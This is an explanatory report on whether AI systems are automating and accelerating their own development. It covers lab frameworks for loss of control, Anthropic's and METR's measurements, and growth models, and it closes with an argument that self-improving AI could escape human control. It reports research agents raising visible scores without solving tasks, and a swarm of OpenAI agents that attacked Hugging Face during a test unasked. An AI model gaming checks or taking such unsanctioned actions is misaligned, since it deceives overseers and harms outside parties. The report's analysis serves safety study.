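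Safety experts disagreed about the rewrite. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all, but under the new version OpenAI could also relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, TheZvi complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas and that its list of changes was incomplete. The complaint about risk areas is fair for autonomous replication but not for self-improvement, which became more prominent.

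According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again, and by the end of November it was proposing industry-wide limits. The first limit would depend on how well people can monitor a model.

Anthropic has changed its wording more often. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into a lower level, where AI could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher level for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its newest model had not crossed the lower level, but conceded that a crossing was getting hard to rule out. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level test.

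Given the timing, Anthropic may have removed the threshold because a model was about to cross it. But the old policy required an analysis of the risks from misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risk without waiting for that. The rewrite still left a gap, and Anthropic acknowledges in its present policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements.

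The new effect test then needed two corrections in five months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. The July revision addressed the case where AI offsets a slowdown, and Anthropic wrote there that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but if it has to keep redefining acceleration, it may struggle to recognise it promptly.

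### Loss of control in official texts

Transformer reports that two government documents, the EU's AI Act and a White House national security memorandum, also flag AI that autonomously develops better AI as a concern. The practical effect of such texts is easier to see in companies' compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

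OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts self-improvement under "loss of control", which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An August 2025 safety framework on METR's website (2025) uses almost the same definition and also lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI models as a possible cause.

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A model at the second tier roughly matches a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many forms of monitoring. A model at the third outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that nobody can rule out that it has escaped human control. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the risk remains too high after safeguards.

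These tiers all describe abilities. None mentions AI research or the speed of progress, and the upper two each require both skill and stealth. An AI that could do all of OpenAI's research but was bad at hiding its actions would reach the Critical level for self-improvement under OpenAI's own framework, but wouldn't fit the top tier here.

The documents also differ in how much harm they count as severe. OpenAI's own framework looks at risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document for regulators sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, but it covers internal use, which matters most for self-improvement, only when the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

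## How much of AI research do AI systems do today?

Most public measurements of automated AI research come from Anthropic, which reports that Claude writes over four-fifths of the company's new code and "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and engineering. OpenAI and Google have said less. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

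These numbers measure different things. A model can write most of a project's code without doing most of the work. Even if it does most of the work, the project may not finish much sooner. The figures tend to be less dramatic the more directly they measure progress.

### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

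Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the fixes didn't save that much labor because nobody would have spent that long on them.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same small research job: make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is strong evidence about one kind of work, where someone has already set the goal and how to score it.

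Evidence about research judgement is weaker. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude usually has better judgement than researchers. The increase is more informative than the level, though it still relies on Claude as the judge.

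In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such polls deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

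The company's most systematic measure is the R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The table combines descriptions from Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* with the shares Anthropic reported.

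| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | None |
| AL4, AI leads | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, AI collaborates | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Roughly two-thirds |
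| AL0 to AL2 | AI plays a smaller part or none | Under 10% |

In February, the share at AL4 was below 1%.

AL5 describes a single task, so it is much easier to reach than fully autonomous RSI. A model that found, fixed and deployed a fix for a small bug on its own would presumably qualify. Anthropic found that Claude doesn't operate even at that level in any category of work it measured.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Claude was therefore assessing its own role, which might bias the result in either direction. An outside rater with the same records could check it.

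The jump from under 1% to 26% may make the underlying change look more sudden than it was. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when the person stops directing the work closely and starts supervising it. If Claude improved steadily at many similar tasks, a lot of them could reach AL4 within a few months of each other. Even so, the jump reflects a big change in how people at the company spend their time.

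The AI contribution looks larger when measured in hours. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. But an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and much of an agent's output may go unread. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so "supervises" in the definition of AL4 can't usually mean that somebody reads it all.

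### OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements, as Anthropic did with its index.

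Like an intern, the system is useful but needs a lot of help. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Because that figure excludes failed tasks, the system must have completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length on its own.

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*. This is one outsider's reading of a company's data, but it is a useful check on the benchmark scores, which kept rising. Models can get much better at problems with clear answers before they get noticeably better at the messier work of research.

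Google has made the vaguest claim. Its employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Without a measurement, this could mean anything from engineers relying heavily on coding agents to a model proposing useful changes to its own training. It isn't evidence that Google is ahead of or behind Anthropic.

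### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important outside evidence so far. From mid-August to late October, METR's staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They wanted to know whether capabilities were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

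Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged that progress overall was about twice as fast, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

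Part of the evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

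METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains why these seem unlikely to have kept it going for a year. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. On the simplest reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the rate, from 1 to 1.9, so without AI Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

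Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a twofold rate of progress unless the two numbers measure quite different things. They probably do, because experiments still have to wait for chips, however quickly staff write them. The extra experiments may also be less promising than the ones staff would have chosen when each took days to write. Some of the gap may exist because staff exaggerated their productivity.

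Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" for such contributions, and METR expects them to play a larger role soon.

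So the best available evidence of acceleration is mainly evidence of people working with AI, not of full autonomy.

The twofold figure is uncertain, partly because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR gives this second reason in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

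Outsiders can do little to settle this question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

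### How Anthropic's own estimate moved

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for acceleration.

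In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports tests of the model, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

Seven weeks later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Mythos 5.2 itself does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain about that too.

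As Zinner points out, both documents can be right, because one describes a single model and the other describes where the research is heading. The September finding is also consistent with the November one, since a speed-up of "at least 1.5" could be 2. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, nobody could have identified the month when the rate reached exactly 2. Still, the estimates all put Anthropic's progress well above its old pace by the autumn, which few people had expected. Thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

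### Two experiments outside the big companies

Company data show what happens when AI and skilled staff work together. Finding out what the AI could do alone requires testing it without their help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't recall the answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

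Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The original authors may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account that its models are better at running experiments than at choosing them.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested something narrower and got a more encouraging result. They work at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents. Their system, AIDE², improves the code around a language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. That code determines how an agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work.

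AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives some code and a measure of how well that code performs, and it keeps editing the code until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent. The system then runs the new version on a set of AI research tasks and scores its solutions on data that the inner agent never sees. If the inner agent a gets a hidden score of r₁ on the first task, r₂ on the second and so on up to task T, its grade is the average:

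g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher grade should mean that the agent uses its money better, not that it spends more. The inner agent can't see the hidden scores, so it can't tune its answers to them.

The researchers left AIDE² running for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, including a new way of choosing which solution to work on next and better ways of compressing the agent's growing memory. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs also made progress but kept only two and four rewrites.

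A system that selects agents for high scores on a set of tasks could easily produce one that is good only at those tasks, so Srikanth and colleagues tested the improved agents on four other benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original set. An earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four, so later rewrites didn't help everywhere. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task.

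The agents also cheated less as the run went on. On a separate set of programming tasks, the first agent raised its visible score without solving the problem 55% of the time, and by the end of the run the rate had fallen to 32%. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%. Nobody had selected directly for less cheating, though hidden scoring tends to penalise solutions that only look good.

By Yudkowsky's distinction, the eight-day run was weak self-improvement, because the accepted rewrites never changed the agent that proposed them. That agent was always Weco's human-engineered one, which ran on a stronger language model than the agents it was rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents as the editor, and it produced rewrites that the system accepted. But the results were too noisy, and more runs too expensive, for them to tell whether it was a better editor than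 Weco's agent.

People also chose the tasks, set the budgets and wrote the rule for keeping a rewrite. Within those limits, the experiment shows that an AI can improve a research agent for days without help, and that the gains can carry over to new problems. It provides no evidence that an AI can train a better language model, which is the more expensive part of building a successor.

### What people still do

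Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that people still choose the goals, decide which results to believe, and decide when to give up on an approach. The last two decisions are hard to hand over to AI systems because a mistake may not show up for weeks. Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, and nothing in METR's later report overturns that finding.

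AI systems can now write most of the code and run most of the well-specified experiments, but they can do only part of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is impressive because the engineers who wrote those bugs are very good, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

As AI takes over the hands-on work, staff spend more time building tools to track what their agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention has become the bottleneck on what the agents can achieve. An obvious way for a company in that position to go faster is to monitor its agents less closely.

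How close this is to full autonomy depends on whether research judgement is just another skill that models will learn. Anthropic suspects that it is. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that breakthroughs that change the whole approach are years apart. A model might then do nearly all of the research without ever having a great idea. Models have also learned other things that once seemed to require a human, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

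That argument is plausible but incomplete. Even routine research involves deciding whether a result is real, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did the engineering but did not satisfy the people who knew the question best. If nobody catches such mistakes, a system could use a lot of compute building on a false result. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement.

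### When full autonomy might arrive

In one of the few forecasts that give probabilities, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. Clark is well informed, but he has a stake in the question because he works for a company that is trying to build such a system first and also warns about it.

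OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. An automated researcher working under human direction would be far more capable than an intern, but it wouldn't amount to fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that in 2027 models could complete tasks that take a person weeks, extrapolating from the length of the software tasks they can already complete. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, by early 2027. Building a frontier model takes many people much longer than that, and a lot of their work isn't divided into separate tasks with a clear end.

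METR's report moved some forecasts earlier. On 9 November 2026, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, though he listed ways it could be wrong, such as mistaken estimates or unnoticed bottlenecks. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment. Such an extrapolation also assumes that models will learn to choose tasks, not just do them.

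By 30 November, Amodei was saying only that models might become able to build their own successors "in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The line comes from an essay in which he asks Congress for a legal speed limit, so he had a reason to make the date sound close. But he published the essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when overstating what the company's models could already do would have been risky.

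## Would a fully autonomous process keep speeding up?

A process accelerates if each improvement arrives sooner than the one before, and autonomy doesn't guarantee this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while further spending on human programmers kept making training faster. The agents' results come from a single run. Acceleration also doesn't require autonomy, since Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace while people still direct the work.

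Cunningham and colleagues avoid the confusion over "recursive self-improvement" by asking about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if staff, chips and every other outside input stay fixed. They keep "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities would reach infinity in a finite time. An AI might be able to do all the research without causing either.

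### A simple model of growth

Let A be an AI system's efficiency, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let E be the total research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Suppose that efficiency rises as a power of that effort:

A = E^r

The exponent r measures how much efficiency improves as total research effort grows. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the efficiency. If r is 0.8, doubling it raises efficiency by only 74%, because good ideas are getting harder to find.

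To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did. But if AI does all the research, a system that is twice as efficient also supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the change in doubling time:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings get shorter, while an r below 1 makes them longer. The table shows the results in months when the first doubling takes six months.

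| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12 | 44 |

Five doublings make the system 32 times as efficient. The three cases reach that point within two years of each other, but the gap grows with further doublings. Ten doublings would take about three years at r = 1.2 and more than twelve at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would occur within 55 months, which is impossible, so something the model leaves out must slow the process before then.

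Even at r = 0.8, the feedback makes progress much faster. If research effort stayed constant, as with a fixed staff and no help from AI, each doubling would take 2.4 times as long as the last, and the five doublings would take 27 years.

Nobody knows the value of r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above 1, and they warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* still gives a probability of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Because these probabilities depend on r, they can't be much more reliable than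 the estimates of it.

### The last few human tasks

The model assumes that AI does everything. If people still have to do some of the tasks, they eventually hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit on research capacity when AI has unlimited computing power but can do only a share α of the tasks:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

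Here L is what the staff could do without AI, and σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When σ is close to 0, extra work barely makes up for a shortage, so automating 90% of the tasks can increase research capacity at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5, the limits are 100-fold and 10,000-fold. For either value of σ, the limit disappears only when AI can do every task.

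So full autonomy matters for speed, but perhaps not for a while. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work. If that corresponds to a tenth of the tasks, a company could leave direction to people and still expand its research capacity about tenfold before those people became the bottleneck, even on the least favourable assumption about σ.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

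Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. Above 1, the outbreak grows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research. With simpler letters than his, it is:

R = c × a / h

The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that gain is lost because ideas fail in testing or never reach the next model, and c is the share that survives. The hardening rate, h, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in each successive development cycle, while its effects fade if R is below 1. In the simple growth model, where nothing is lost, R equals r.

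Suppose a is 1.5 and h is 1. If 60% of the gain survives, R is 0.9, and if 80% survives, R is 1.2. Autonomy isn't a term in this calculation. R could be above 1 for a company with a large staff that is good at picking out the AI's best ideas, and below 1 for a system that runs alone but produces mostly unusable work.

Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R in Burtsev's basic model. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that improvements are leading to further improvements, and a process whose R has only just passed 1 may look ordinary. The time it takes for an improvement to reach the next model also limits the pace. If R is 1.5 and that delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however much research the company does in between.

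Burtsev also applies R to several companies that learn from one another. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, the pair has an R of 1.2. Together their process is self-amplifying, but neither company would find this if it looked only at itself.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition. They estimate that making training algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the return to research, r in the simple model, is about 1. On these estimates, the loop can sustain itself only if a 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

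Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, researchers could not yet show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is probably getting stronger.

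The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The paper gets a return of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but it also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold. With that figure alone changed, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. On the other hand, staff probably overstate their gains, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The two figures behind the 9% also concern different models, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

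In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That level of confidence seems right. The calculation is most useful for identifying what companies would have to publish, such as how much they spend on running AI for research. There is almost no data on that spending.

### Limited computing power

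AI systems that do research need chips to run on and additional chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, as opposed to final training runs, used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, research labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so AI research could accelerate without more chips. The second version accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and found that the two were strong complements, so extra labour achieved little without more chips. Neither answer is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computing and wages.

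If chips are the bottleneck, the pace of improvement depends on how fast construction goes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. An AI that can redesign its training code overnight would still have to wait for the building to be finished.

Better algorithms may need bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Their formula for the extreme case is capability = T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing unless T also rises.

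But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different methods, as university laboratories already do. Better models also bring in money for more chips, though this is slower and depends on customers and builders. Of the things that might slow the process, compute seems to me the easiest to measure, but past data can't show what an AI would discover if it had to make do with the chips it had.

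### The time that experiments take

Even unlimited chips wouldn't make research instantaneous. Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Some of the calculations in training a model also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but shortening each run takes something else, such as faster chips.

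A large population of AI researchers also has to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results. Copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, so the thousandth copy may add little. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute will lead to more and more repetition, and that progress will be "more linear than exponential".

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for working in parallel improve. If the tools keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual argument for an explosion still holds. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

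Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI agents can share code, notes and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with agents could bring a large one-off gain in coordination. Each agent can also become a better researcher, which helps even if adding more agents doesn't. Researchers have barely studied how these effects balance. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

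### Ideas that get harder to find

The simple model already includes this effect, since a lower r means ideas run out faster. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve some parts of the work much more than others, which would produce a "growth spurt" that fades.

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and AI could reduce the cost no further. Some components also have limits of their own. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company therefore can't expect every part of its work to improve as much as Anthropic's small training task, on which Claude achieved a 52-fold gain.

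A new kind of AI model could lead to a new supply of ideas. Burtsev's model allows for this and can produce several bursts of acceleration. Each burst fades as researchers exhaust one approach, and another begins when they find a new one. For a fully autonomous process to continue this way, the AI would have to find the new approaches itself, which takes the research judgement in which current systems are weakest.

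### Evaluation and self-generated data

A system can't build on an improvement it doesn't recognize. It could generate a million ideas a day and still stall if it couldn't pick out the good ones. This is why the surviving share, c, matters so much in Burtsev's formula.

Progress would probably be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in areas where computers can check the answers, such as software, games and mathematics, than across all abilities. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further and argues that automating AI research isn't enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

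One reply is that AI can help build better tests, and hidden scoring did seem to discourage cheating in Weco's experiment. Another is that a system good only at checkable tasks might still discover something with wider uses. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating the model after release. Even so, someone or something would still have to judge the results in areas where checking isn't easy.

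Training on a model's own output can make the problem worse. Suppose that one in every thousand training examples shows some rare fact, and that each model writes a thousand examples to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a successor trained only on those examples never learns the fact and can't pass it on. Over many generations, rare knowledge disappears and errors can accumulate, a process researchers call model collapse.

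That applies to a closed system without a filter, and companies don't have to train models that way. AlphaZero could keep learning from its own games because the rules determined who had won. In mathematics and code, proof checkers and software tests can similarly reject bad examples before the next model is trained on them. For other subjects, the supply of good data depends on good evaluation, so the two limits are largely the same.

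Cunningham and colleagues report disagreement about how much data will matter. One view is that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, while another is that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. Filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time gain for companies. Building new reinforcement learning tasks seems easier to continue, and AI systems could help design them.

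### What speed changes for the safety argument

If the process keeps speeding up, developers have less time to add safeguards between generations. At r = 1.2, the fifth doubling of efficiency takes under four months, while Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries.

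Waiting for visible acceleration before acting would be risky, since a self-amplifying process may look ordinary at first. Burtsev suggests watching whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. In his model, a longer delay between generations would slow the amplification but wouldn't by itself bring R below 1.

Slow growth gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes, and makes a sudden leap beyond everyone else's models less likely. But the extra time helps only if somebody is examining the models, because ten generations that no person has checked could drift as far from their developers' intentions in ten years as in one.

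Slow feedback can also have a large effect over time. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R stays below 1 throughout, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the date means little, but the example shows why an R below 1 doesn't guarantee safety. However, slow growth would make it easier to keep people in the process, because a company that refused full autonomy would give up less speed.

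## Why might people lose control of AI that builds its successors?

People could lose control of self-improving AI without any model being hostile to them. A fault in one model might pass to the next, escape the people checking the work, and become harder to remove with each generation. Set out as numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Current alignment methods are unreliable.
2. A misaligned system can pass its faults to its successor, by accident or on purpose.
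3. People can't check the work as fast as AI produces it.
4. Later generations may be harder to correct or stop.
5. So taking people out of the process before anyone has fixed the first three problems risks an irreversible loss of control.

The evidence is good for the first and third premises, patchy for the second and mostly speculative for the fourth.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI made versions of this argument. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was that AI progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which broadly supports his claim about the pace.

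His other reason was the July incident, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one person's guess about future capabilities, based on a real incident.

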